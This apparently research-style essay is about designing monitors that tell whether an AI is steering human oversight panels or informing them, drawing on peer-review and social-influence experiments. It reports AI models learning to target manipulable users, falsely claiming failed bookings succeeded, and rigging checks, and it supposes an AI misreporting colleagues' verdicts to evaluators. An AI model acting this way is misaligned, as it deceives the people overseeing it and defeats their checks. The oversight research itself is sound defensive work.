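*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the problem with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Ian may have copied Joey, they may have become friends because they both like thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing.

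The economist Charles Manski described a closely related difficulty in 1993. He called it the reflection problem, because an observer who sees a person and a mirror image move together cannot tell from the movements which causes the other. Members of a group may behave alike because they affect one another, share traits or face the same circumstances. Manski showed that data on individuals and their group's average behaviour generally cannot separate these explanations without strong assumptions.

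A small calculation shows why. Many panels score software for safety, and the monitor knows from earlier work how lenient each member is. Write *x* for a member's leniency and *y* for the member's score, with capitals for the panel's averages. If members move halfway towards their panel's average score, then

y = ½x + ½Y

Averaging both sides over the panel gives Y = ½X + ½Y, so Y equals X, and each score is

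y = ½x + ½X

Scores of ½x + ½X could also arise if members never communicate but managers tend to send safer software to more lenient panels. The scores would be identical in the two cases, although members influence each other only in the first.

Manski's argument concerns the group's average. Shalizi and Thomas show that following particular pairs of people over time also fails when similar people end up connected, which is known as homophily. If C and D work together because they are alike, C's earlier verdict gives some information about the traits they share, and those traits also affect D's later verdict. C's verdict will therefore help to predict D's even if D never sees it. Managers who group evaluators by speciality would create this pattern on a panel. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that connected people often share an environment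 too, as when C and D receive the same security bulletin.

The direction of the relationship does not prove influence either. Christakis and Fowler, who studied the spread of obesity among friends, looked at pairs in which only one person named the other as a friend. If the named friend's weight predicted the namer's better than the reverse, that seemed to be evidence of influence, since shared circumstances should affect both alike. Shalizi and Thomas tested this reasoning on 400 simulated people who had no effect on each other and whose outcomes changed only according to a hidden trait. People tended to befriend others with a similar trait and to name friends whose trait was near the middle of the range. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the difference between the two directions had the sign that real contagion would produce, compared with the roughly 50% expected from an unbiased test.

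One remedy that Shalizi and Thomas discuss would suit a panel. The monitor finds a person, F, who resembles D as much as C does but whose verdicts D never sees. If D's verdicts follow C's no more closely than they follow F's, similarity is enough to explain the pattern. If they follow C's more closely, the difference is probably due to influence, although F may differ from C in ways nobody recorded. An experiment avoids that doubt by choosing at random who goes first, as *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020) did with the reviewer who opened the discussion.

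### Lone dissenters, senior reviewers and chairs

Records from the ICLR conference show how strongly a change in one reviewer's score can be associated with a paper's acceptance. Arbuzov and colleagues looked at papers that one reviewer scored at least two points below every other reviewer, while the other scores were within two points of each other. About three in ten of the papers that authors did not withdraw had such a low score. In 2025, the low score rose for 49% of these papers. ICLR accepted 53% of the papers whose low score rose and 19% of those whose low score did not. In 2024, the acceptance rates were 54% and 18%.

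This gap cannot be attributed simply to one reviewer's change of mind. A convincing reply from the authors could have persuaded both the reviewer and the area chair, who makes the decision. The reviewer might also have raised the score after learning which way the decision was going, and the records do not show which came first. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) notes that area chairs often encourage reviewers to reach a consensus when their scores are far apart. The study had no control group of reviewers who never saw the other reviews, so it could not attribute the convergence in scores to co-reviewers alone.

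Arbuzov and colleagues also traced the rise in agreement to particular ratings. They took the first-round ratings from 2025 and substituted final values only for ratings at least 1.5 points below the same paper's other reviews. These were about 18% of all ratings, but the correlation between two reviews of a paper rose from 0.15 to 0.29, most of the way to its final value of 0.33. When they substituted final values only for the other ratings, the correlation was 0.14. A monitor could use the same method to find which members' changes account for a panel's convergence, but not why those members changed.

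*A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence about influence. At UAI, a conference on uncertainty in AI, the researchers randomly divided 701 submissions and their reviewers into two groups. In one group only, reviewers could see each other's names during discussion. Final decisions were closer to senior reviewers' scores when names were visible, a difference that chance would produce about 4% of the time. Because the groups were random, this is reasonable evidence that showing names gave senior reviewers more weight. It doesn't show that they deserved that weight.

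Two simpler statistics would not have revealed the change. The acceptance rate was almost the same with hidden names (36.0%) as with visible ones (36.7%). When names were visible, senior reviewers wrote fewer messages per paper than junior ones (0.40 against 0.57), so a monitor who looked for the most talkative member would probably have watched the wrong people.

The chair of a grant panel is another difficult case. In the NIH procedure that Pier and colleagues followed, the chair summarises the discussion just before the three assigned readers announce their final scores. A lead-lag measure would therefore put the chair first on every application, even if the chair influenced nobody. Leave-one-out influence would probably understate the chair's role, because the chair gives at most one of about ten scores. But after the chair's remark about the Molloy application moved all three readers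 to a 5, the NIH rule on score ranges required everyone else to give a 5 or announce that they disagreed.

Such influence can come from knowledge. Coveney, Herbert and colleagues (2017), in *‘Are you siding with a personality or the grant proposal?’*, interviewed members of two Australian grant panels. Interviewees suggested that one person could decide a grant's fate with a carefully worded sentence. But they also complained that the relevant expert often had to leave the room under conflict-of-interest rules, and several thought that specialised proposals then did badly. These are impressions, not measurements, but they illustrate that removing a person, unlike deleting a vote, also removes that person's knowledge, so a panel that decides differently without its specialist may be deciding worse.

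### When an AI chooses its targets

No AI was trying to steer the people in those studies. An AI trying to steer a panel might focus on the members most likely to give way, and a 2024 experiment shows that ordinary training can produce such targeting.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models to earn approval from simulated users. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. In one setting, users described temptations such as drug use to a therapy chatbot. The researchers made some users "gameable": these users approved when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour, while the rest approved of sound advice. Nobody told the chatbot to manipulate anyone. After each round, the researchers trained it further on the replies that users had liked and disliked.

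Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from how they described themselves. It encouraged their harmful plans while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored the same as before training. Adding ordinary safety training did little to stop the harmful behaviour in this setting, but it improved the test scores.

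Averages over evaluators could hide targeting in the same way. If 100 evaluators each wrongly accept 20% of dangerous software, and an AI raises that to 90% for two of them, the overall rate rises only from 20% to 21.4%. The damage could be much greater on panels where either of those two casts the deciding vote or influences how other members vote.

Williams and colleagues also used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped a booking assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to recognise as manipulation.

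The users were simulated, and the main model had only 8 billion parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often current systems would target real people. Williams and colleagues also note that paid annotators are normally harder to target than users, because the model has no information about who will grade it and can only learn tricks that work on average. They make an exception for annotators who talk to the model. That exception covers evaluators who question an AI about its software, since their questions reveal what they know and what worries them.

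Later work suggests that models can use such clues. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that small signs of identity in a user's writing affected models' answers about medicine, law, politics, benefits and pay. Models were more likely to slant answers to factual questions in a conservative direction for older users and a liberal one for younger users. They were responding to broad social groups rather than recognizing particular people, and there is no sign that they did so in pursuit of a goal.

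Predicting one person's verdicts seems harder. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes a system that simulates a specific evaluator from their past judgments, on-screen behaviour and explanations. The paper argues that final verdicts alone are not enough for this, and cites earlier evidence that models struggle to infer individual preferences from statements about values. An AI with access to a panel's detailed records would have much more information for predicting each member's verdicts than one that saw only the votes.

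Atla, a company that builds AI judges, has proposed a direct test for tailoring. An AI has the same kind of conversation with a judge under three conditions: it is told the judge's true identity, a false one or none. If it guesses the judge's identity correctly more often than chance would predict, it can recognise judges. If it scores better with the true identity than with the false one, it is adapting to the judge. Atla published a plan without results, and its judges were AI models, but the design would work with human evaluators. A higher acceptance rate when the AI knows it is talking to C would be a reason to examine those conversations, but it would not prove manipulation, because a good explainer also adapts to the listener.

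### An informed member or a steered one?

Two explanations fit the six cases in the first table. C may be the panel's security specialist, who notices on a second reading that the suspicious code is harmless and tells the others. Or the AI may have persuaded C, and the others then trusted C's judgment. In both explanations, C switches first, the others follow and the decision changes.

Cases whose right answer emerges later can help to distinguish steered members from specialists. If half the software on which C leads is safe, a steered C who always switches to "accept" will be right half the time. A specialist's switches might be right 80% of the time. If passing requires at least 14 correct switches in 20 resolved cases, about 6% of steered members would pass and 9% of specialists would fail. The monitor must choose the cases carefully, because some faults in accepted software never surface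 in use. Counting every accepted program without a known fault as safe would make a steered member look accurate.

The second useful comparison is between cases where C had contact with the AI and cases where C did not. If C is a specialist relying on independent knowledge, C should lead colleagues in both kinds of case, sometimes from "accept" to "reject". If the AI is steering C, C should lead mainly after contact, and towards the verdict the AI favours.

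| | C's switches usually prove right | C's switches prove right no more often than chance |
|---|---|---|
| C leads with or without AI contact | C is probably a specialist | C is probably persuasive but mistaken |
| C leads mainly after AI contact | The AI probably gave C good evidence | The AI may have steered C |

This comparison is reliable only if contact is random. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, Louis and colleagues (2026) found that ICLR reviewers raised 27.0% of scores when the authors replied to the review, but only 2.7% when they did not. Authors may have replied mostly when they had a good answer or saw a chance of success, so the replies may not have caused the whole difference. Evaluators may likewise turn to the AI when they are already unsure, and the AI may approach those it expects to persuade. If the monitor randomly chooses which members can question the AI on each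 case, neither kind of choice can explain a difference between cases with and without contact. If a member then leads the panel to wrong acceptances mainly after contact, the AI's errors probably enter through that member, whether or not the AI is honest.

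## What does comparing blind with shared-information conditions show?

Randomly choosing which members can question the AI helps a monitor locate where the AI's errors enter a panel. The other members may then spread or correct them. To measure which they do, the monitor has to compare members who see each other's verdicts with members who don't.

An evaluator can be blind to colleagues' verdicts or to the AI's summary. Someone who hasn't seen the verdicts may still have studied the summary, and someone who hasn't opened the summary may have heard colleagues quote from it. An experiment that varies only one kind of blindness can't separate the AI's influence from the evaluators' influence on one another.

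### Varying both kinds of blindness

To vary both, the monitor randomly assigns panels to four conditions. In two of them the members judge alone, and in the other two they see each other's verdicts and arguments before giving their final verdicts. Within each pair, only one set of panels receives the AI's input. Suppose that the AI favours "accept" and that the members' final verdicts support it at these rates:

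| | Without the AI's input | With the AI's input | Effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact among members | 50% | 55% | 5 points |
| Contact among members | 50% | 70% | 20 points |

The group's amplification of the AI's influence is the difference between the two effects:

amplification = (70 − 50) − (55 − 50) = 15 points

Statisticians call this a difference in differences. Here the AI persuades few people directly, but those few may persuade others.

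The monitor needs all four conditions. If contact alone made panels more lenient, raising support without the AI from 50% to 65%, the amplification would be (70 − 65) − (55 − 50) = 0. A monitor who looked only at the panels with AI input would still see support rise from 55% to 70% and might blame the AI.

Amplification can also be negative. If one member finds a false claim in the summary and tells the others, contact may bring support back down from 55% to 50%. An AI can steer a panel without amplification. If a slanted summary raises support from 50% to 70% whether or not the members talk, amplification is zero, so the monitor should always report the AI's effect without contact as well.

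The calculation should use members' verdicts, not the panel's decisions, because majority voting magnifies small shifts even when members don't influence each other. For example, five independent evaluators who each accept 55% of the time produce a majority for acceptance 59% of the time.

Amplification can result from either steering or learning, so the monitor must also measure accuracy. Suppose that 70 of every 100 programs are safe. Without the AI or contact with each other, evaluators accept 45 safe programs and 5 dangerous ones, so they judge 70 programs correctly. With both, they accept 70 programs. These might be 68 safe programs and 2 dangerous ones, for 96 correct judgments, or 50 safe and 20 dangerous, for only 60. Support rises by 20 points in both cases, but discussion has spread good evidence in the first and a mistake in the second. With enough planted cases, the monitor can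 calculate the same difference in differences for accuracy. A negative result would mean that contact made the AI's influence less helpful or more harmful.

### What contact does without an AI

Nobody appears to have run all four conditions with an AI that favours a particular verdict. Several experiments without AI have compared contact with no contact, but their results differ too much for a monitor to safely guess how contact alone would affect a panel.

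In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs, while others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided the second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. They ran the experiment twice, and the second time the site listed the songs in order of popularity, which made the counts harder to ignore.

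In every world, downloads were more concentrated on a few hits than among the visitors who chose independently. The worlds also had different hits, and a song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both the concentration and the variation were larger in the second run. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among independent visitors. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could do well or badly.

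Listeners in the same world largely agreed about which songs were good, but listeners in different worlds disagreed. The physicians who discussed hospital records in pairs showed the same pattern, with disagreement between pairs. No one was manipulating the listeners, so a panel that converges on an odd verdict may have done so because of chance early on. Songs have no correct ranking, so the experiment can't show whether contact made people's judgments worse.

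In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students six questions with known answers, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, in groups of 12, and gave five successive estimates of each answer. For two of the questions, they learned nothing about each other's estimates. For two, they saw the group's average after each round, and for the other two they saw every estimate. The researchers paid only for accuracy, so students had no financial reason to conform.

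Students' estimates converged when they saw each other's estimates and hardly changed when they did not. The error of the group's combined estimate fell only slightly, and the true answer tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range. Students still became more confident. A monitor that weights panels by their confidence would therefore give more weight to those that had talked, whether or not talking had helped.

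The students' first estimates already varied more in the condition without contact. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that people who expect others to see their answers may avoid extreme ones. If so, a blind verdict from someone who expects to discuss it differs from one from someone who will work alone throughout. Comparing each panel's votes before and after discussion would miss this effect, which is a reason to keep some panels without contact from start to finish.

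### When contact makes a group more accurate

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) challenged the pessimistic reading of that result. They randomly assigned 1,360 people to groups of 40 and asked each person to estimate quantities, such as the number of sweets in a jar, three times. In some groups, each person saw the average estimate of four others between rounds. In other groups, 39 people saw only the estimate of one central person, chosen at random. In control groups, people had no contact with each other.

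The table shows the error of the group's average, measured in standard deviations of the first estimates.

| Contact between members | Fall in disagreement | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Each person sees four others | 43% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| One central person, who pulls the group towards the truth | 42% (both central rows) | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| One central person, who pulls the group away from the truth | | 0.84 | 1.01 |

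When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's error fell in 12 of 13 trials. People with accurate first estimates tended to revise them less than others who were equally far from their neighbours' estimates, so the group moved towards the better-informed members. When one person was at the centre, the result depended on that person's first guess.

Disagreement fell by almost the same proportion in both kinds of network, so tracking convergence alone would not have shown which kind was helping. The central position also shows how much an AI could gain by persuading one well-connected member, such as a chair who relays everyone's views. Track records could not have been used to choose a safe person for that position, because accuracy on one kind of question was almost unrelated to accuracy on another. However, skill at reviewing software is probably more consistent across questions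 than skill at guessing the contents of jars.

In a dissertation with the same title, Becker (2018) argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect such an improvement. He also points out that its students must have become more accurate individually, because their disagreement fell a lot while the group's error barely changed. Given the identity linking a group's error to its members' errors and their disagreement, this could only happen if the members' errors fell too. Farrell later reanalyzed the data and confirmed that individual accuracy had improved.

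Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total and concluded that the effect of contact depends jointly on how centralised the network is and how people's first estimates are distributed. In the Zurich experiment, for example, the average guess for Switzerland's population density was 2,644 people per square kilometre, while the typical guess was about 130 and the truth was 184. Showing students such averages pulled low guesses upwards, which happened to be the right direction. On questions where people tend to overestimate, the same procedure might have made guesses less accurate.

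An oversight panel therefore needs its own figures for contact among its members without AI, measured on the kind of cases it normally judges and with its usual way of communicating.

### Planting a false vote or score

Other researchers have inserted a false opinion and measured how people responded. This resembles what an AI would be doing if it made sure the panel saw a favourable vote early or misreported what colleagues think, except that the researchers did the manipulating.

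Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013, *Social Influence Bias*) ran a five-month experiment on a news site where users vote comments up or down. They randomly gave some new comments one artificial up-vote and others one artificial down-vote. Most of the 101,281 comments received neither (95,290, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*). According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with an artificial up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up than the next person to see an untreated one. The effect lasted, and the artificially up-voted comments had final ratings 25% higher on average. Artificial down-votes attracted more down-votes but also corrective up-votes, and the two roughly cancelled out.

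Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the votes had to be random because a comment with high early ratings may simply be good. Planting C's vote at random would likewise show whether colleagues follow C or only agree with C, but a monitor could ethically do this only in exercises where no real approval depends on the result.

An artificial vote might also change who votes without changing anyone's opinion. The researchers followed the same users over time and found little sign that the artificial votes had attracted a different kind of voter. Taylor concludes that changes of opinion explain at least a significant part of the effect.

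The difference between up-votes and down-votes suggests that a monitor should test both directions. An AI that wants its work accepted would push verdicts toward approval, the direction that users of this site failed to correct. But the pattern may not apply to panels. Duncan Watts, who worked on the music experiment, asked in the MIT News article whether the positive bias was peculiar to the site. Herding also varied by topic, appearing for comments on politics, business and culture but not for those on economics, IT or general news.

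Experts are also influenced by others' judgments. Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) asked 277 academics from seven US medical schools to judge 47 proposals for early-stage biomedical research, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* (2019). Each reviewer scored a proposal alone, saw scores that the researchers had invented and attributed to anonymous colleagues, and could then revise their own. *Prior and Prejudice* (2020) reports that 47% of reviewers changed their score, and that all but one of about 185 changes were towards the invented scores.

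Those scores contained no information about the proposals, so none of the revisions reflected learning. Revising was still sensible. In *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from 'peers'*, Teplitskiy told Times Higher Education that taking other opinions into account is generally good, especially when they come from serious experts. An AI that misreports colleagues' verdicts would exploit this habit, and nothing in the revisions themselves would look unreasonable.

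Susceptibility also varied. Women were 13.9% more likely than men to revise, and the most highly cited reviewers revised 24% less often than others. In the estimation groups with equal contacts, contact helped because accurate people revised their estimates least. If the most eminent people revise least instead, contact helps only to the extent that eminence correlates with accuracy.

### Changing who speaks first

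A monitor can test the influence of early opinions by randomly choosing who speaks first, without using made-up opinions. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* describes such a test at ICML in 2020. Experiments like this are uncommon. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews experiments that researchers have run inside working peer-review systems and describes causal research on the subject as limited.

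At ICML, reviewers first submitted reviews and scores, from 1 to 6. They then read the authors' reply and the other reviews and discussed the paper. Ivan Stelmakh and his co-authors chose 1,544 papers that looked borderline and had received differing scores. For 755 of them, picked at random, they asked the reviewer who had given the highest score to open the discussion, and for the other 789, the reviewer who had given the lowest.

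Asking someone to open a discussion also makes that person more likely to take part. At an earlier conference, reviewers had posted messages in only 30% of the discussions open to them. If Stelmakh and his co-authors had only invited an opener, they would have brought more favourable reviewers into one group's discussions and more critical reviewers into the other's. Acceptance rates might then have differed even if nobody followed the first speaker. So they then asked the reviewer at the opposite extreme to contribute, and sent both reviewers the same number of reminders. The reviewers did not know about the experiment.

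| | Favourable reviewer asked to open | Critical reviewer asked to open |
|---|---|---|
| Most favourable reviewer opened | 53% | 9% |
| Most critical reviewer opened | 15% | 59% |
| Average first-round score of the opener | 4.03 | 2.76 |
| Most favourable reviewer took part | 79% | 79% |
| Most critical reviewer took part | 87% | 84% |
| Change in the average score | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Change in the spread of scores | −0.23 | −0.21 |
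| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% |

The requests changed who spoke first but barely changed who took part. Papers with a favourable opener did slightly worse, whereas they should have done better if reviewers had followed the opener. A difference that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time (p = 0.122).

Discussion did bring reviewers' scores closer together. The standard deviation of scores on a paper started at about 1.1 in both groups and fell by about a fifth in each. The scores converged on the first-round average rather than on the opener's view. Favourable openers lowered their own scores by 0.10 on average and critical openers raised theirs by 0.20, while the other reviewers' changes offset these. There was no detectable herding on the first speaker, since scores converged on the same average whoever began. The convergence is not evidence of learning either, as the replay of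 ICLR ratings showed.

The trial could have missed only a small benefit from favourable openers. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in acceptance rates runs from 8 percentage points higher with critical openers to 1 point higher with favourable ones. The requests changed the opener in about 44% of discussions. If they affected acceptance only by changing who spoke first, having the most favourable reviewer open instead of the most critical one raised those papers' chances of acceptance by at most about 2 percentage points (0.01 / 0.44).

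That limit applies to people who have already committed themselves. Every reviewer had submitted a written review, and all could read the others before the discussion began, so whoever opened it had little new to reveal. In the experiment with the false lights, students who first wrote down and signed their own answer also made far fewer errors. The ICML result is encouraging for panels that record blind verdicts before discussion, but we can't assume it holds for panels that begin by talking. It also doesn't rule out other kinds of influence, such as the extra weight that senior reviewers gained at UAI when their names were visible.

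Earlier experiments had found that the first proposal in a discussion predicts a group's decision well. In two of them, the first speakers were volunteers, who may be forceful enough to win whenever they speak. When Weisband (1992) picked the first speaker at random, that person had much less influence. If ordinary records show that panels usually side with the first speaker, a monitor should therefore randomise the speaking order before concluding that it matters.

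With the five evaluators, the monitor could randomly choose whether C speaks first or last in each case. If the panel accepts more software when C speaks first, but only when C has talked to the AI, the AI is probably benefiting from C's early position. Random order also offers modest protection, because the AI can't predict who will speak first and plan around it.

### Why the monitor must randomise whole panels

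The AI's full effect shows up only in a comparison with panels in which nobody has seen its input. The simplest experiment, which gives the AI's summary to some members of each panel and compares them with the rest, fails once members talk. Suppose C reads the summary and accepts, and D, who has not read it, accepts because C did. The AI changed both verdicts, but it appears to have had no effect because C and D agree.

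Randomising whole panels reduces the number of independent observations, because verdicts from members who influence each other are not independent. Becker and colleagues treated each network of 40 as a single observation, so their 1,040 participants who had contact with others yielded only 26 observations.

To see what this means for oversight, suppose the monitor wants to detect a rise in support from 50% to 60%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. If all verdicts were independent, the number needed in each condition would be

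n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the false-alarm risk and the 0.84 to the chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.6, the answer is about 385.

Now suppose that verdicts within a panel of five have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for effective votes that Kohli applied to AI judges, the five members count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 1.67 independent evaluators. The monitor therefore needs 385 / 1.67, or about 230 panels in each condition. That makes about 2,300 verdicts across the two conditions. If each verdict takes an hour, one full-time reviewer would need more than a year to produce them.

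Larger panels hardly help. Ten members with the same correlation provide as much information as 1.82 independent evaluators, so the monitor would still need about 210 panels and nearly twice as many people. Ignoring the correlation is worse, because a monitor that ran 77 panels per condition and treated their 385 verdicts as independent would raise a false alarm about 26% of the time instead of 5%.

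Measuring amplification requires more panels because it combines the uncertainty of four conditions instead of two. With the rates in the first table, detecting an amplification of 15 points takes about 200 panels in each condition, or 800 in total. Detecting 10 points would take about 1,840 in total. These totals assume a correlation of 0.5 in every condition and are probably somewhat too high, since members who never meet should be less correlated.

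The monitor can need fewer panels by sending the same cases to panels in every condition. Verdicts within a panel correlate partly because its members judge the same case, and differences between cases cancel when both conditions use the same ones. If cases account for 0.3 of the 0.5 correlation, the two-condition experiment needs about 115 panels per condition instead of 230, provided the AI's effect is similar from case to case.

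The same people can also serve more than once. In the Zurich experiment, each group answered questions under all three conditions, in random order. An oversight panel could also judge many cases, but its members' shared habits would make its verdicts correlated, so 23 cases from each of ten panels provide less information than one case from each of 230 panels. A panel that picks up a good or bad argument from the AI may also keep using it in later cases that it is supposed to judge without the AI, which would make the AI's measured effect smaller than its real effect.

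## Which monitoring design would separate manipulation from learning?

A panel's verdicts can look the same whether its members learned from the AI or were manipulated by it. To tell which happened, the monitor needs something the AI did not influence, such as a known answer, a later outcome, a panel that never saw the AI's input, or a change the monitor makes at random.

The same requirement arises in detecting whether an AI system in training has faked its own results. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies AI systems that interfere with several measurements at once, so that a task appears to have succeeded when it has not. One of its four datasets contains short programs in which a robber may take a diamond from a vault, and three checks report whether the diamond is still there. Some programs remove the diamond and also rig the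 checks. Detectors could use a trusted set of simple programs, on which the checks are always correct, and an untrusted set, on which they may be wrong. The best detectors beat simple baselines on most datasets but were far from perfect. Overseers of real work have a similar difficulty, because they know the right answers mainly for cases they understand, and an AI could most easily mislead them about the others.

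A trusted set also has to be clean. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested this on an image classifier with a hidden trigger that changes its answers. When 5% of the trusted set contained the same trigger, the chance that the detector ranked a triggered image as more suspicious than a normal one fell from 99.7% to 87.8% in the worst-affected of three versions. A different trigger in the trusted set made almost no difference. A panel's answer key would have the corresponding flaw if the AI being judged had helped write it.

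Five components could give a panel's monitor a clean reference.

| Component | If members are learning | If the AI is steering them |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed first verdicts | They mostly change from wrong to right, in both directions | They change towards the AI-favoured verdict, right or wrong |
| Unexposed panel on a random share of cases | The panels differ mainly where the AI supplied evidence that survives a check | The exposed panel leans towards the AI even where its claims fail a check |
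| Planted cases | They accept fewer dangerous programs and reject fewer safe ones | They accept more dangerous programs |
| Later outcomes | Accepted software fails less often | Accepted software fails more often |
| Reversal of the side the AI argues | Verdicts follow the truth | Verdicts follow the side |

### Sealed first verdicts

Each evaluator records a sealed verdict, which nobody can edit later, before any contact with the AI or with colleagues. A second sealed verdict, recorded after contact with the AI but before discussion with colleagues, separates the AI's influence from that of colleagues.

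Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, kept a record of this kind. Their participants answered a two-option question about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate in which two copies of an AI argued for opposite answers, and answered again. Some of them then discussed the question in small groups and answered a third time. In those groups, accuracy was 52.0% before the debate, 63.0% after it, and 62.2% after the discussion. The gain after the debate could still be chance, but without the middle verdicts, readers might have attributed it to the discussion. When the researchers instead combined separate verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

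The same paper also tested panels of AI judges, whose earlier verdicts show whether conformity moved them toward the right answer or away from it. On panels of seven copies of one model, minority members gave up right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong answers only 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models, they gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong answers 27.8% of the time. Final verdicts alone would show convergence on both kinds of panel.

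The main drawback is time, because a serious first review takes nearly as long as a complete one. If evaluators skim the software because they expect to revise their verdict later, the baseline is poor and almost any later change will look like learning. People also change their minds on a second look without any AI, so the monitor needs some cases in which members only reread the software before giving their second verdict. Signing their answers helped students resist the false lights, but sealing a verdict, which is a similar commitment, might also make evaluators resist good evidence.

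### A standing unexposed panel

The monitor can send a random tenth of real cases to a second panel that never sees the AI's summary or talks to the AI. Random selection matters because managers would otherwise tend to send the panel the difficult cases.

If the unexposed panel is the same size as the exposed one and judges one program in ten, it adds a tenth to the reviewing work, but results come slowly. Suppose the exposed panel accepts 60% of programs and the unexposed panel 50%, and they disagree on 30% of programs. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the monitor needs about 230 programs judged by both panels. By then, the exposed panel will have judged about 2,300.

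The comparison is misleading if the unexposed panel was stricter to begin with. Drawing both panels at random from the same pool makes a large initial difference less likely, and the sealed first verdicts help to measure any that remains. If the exposed members were already 8 points more lenient before they saw the AI's input, that input explains only 2 points of the 10-point gap between the panels. Influence from earlier cases could still explain some or all of the other 8.

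### Planted cases

Airports already use planted cases on a large scale. Software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage that security staff check, and many countries require this. The share of inserted weapons that staff detect helps determine who needs more training.

Making the insertions realistic is difficult. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) had 51 professional screeners rate 600 X-ray images from their own airport into which software had inserted a weapon. They judged 34% unrealistic because of a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through another object, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The rate was 65% when the weapon was placed among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was placed in a bag. Staff at this airport detected 88%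 of inserted weapons. If they caught all the unrealistic ones, they caught only about 82% of the rest. Similarly, a panel that recognises its planted cases will look more accurate than it is.

Planted cases can also change how people work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, where only a tenth of the displays contained a T. Adding displays that always contained a T, followed by feedback, helped students find the rare Ts in the ordinary displays. In later experiments, the benefit went mainly to targets that resembled the added ones, and it seemed to come from a belief that targets were common. An oversight panel that keeps finding planted security holes may become better at finding security holes but no better at finding other dangers. The monitor should vary the faults it plants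 and not assume that results on planted cases apply to faults it has never planted.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI's advice instead of in the cases. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten aspects, from 1 to 5, without help. They then saw an AI's score and reasons for each aspect, rated their agreement, and could revise their own score. The researchers had altered 34 of the AI's 120 scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the alterations. They later discarded eight of the planted errors, keeping only those where the experts' consensus was clear and the mistake could be detected from the video.

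The experts caught 44% of the remaining 26 errors, or about 11 each. An error counted as caught if the expert rated their agreement with the AI's score 1 or 2 out of 5. They caught 51% of the undeserved praise and 40% of the undeserved criticism. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. They also objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores.

If five evaluators caught errors independently at this rate, at least one would object to 94% of errors, but a majority would object to only 39%. The monitor should therefore keep each evaluator's objections, even though at least one evaluator would also object to 41% of the AI's correct scores.

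The experts usually changed nothing when they recognised an error. They revised 21% of their own scores where the AI's advice contained a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Of the revisions made after planted errors, 17% moved towards the false score and away from the right one. The errors did limited damage, perhaps because the experts had already committed to a score. But the researchers had chosen the errors, and the AI was not trying to mislead anyone.

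On the scores that the researchers did not alter, agreement among the experts rose from an alpha of 0.38 to 0.50 after they saw the advice, and their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. Some of this was probably learning. For instance, all 12 experts had accepted a video's wrong statement about when a dividing cell copies its DNA, and the AI pointed out the mistake. However, nobody rescored the videos without AI advice, so practice could explain part of the gain. The answer key also came from a researcher who had read the AI's comments. The drop in error shrank from 0.14 points to between 0.05 and 0.10 when measured against keys based only on the experts' unaided scores.

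### When evaluators already know the answer

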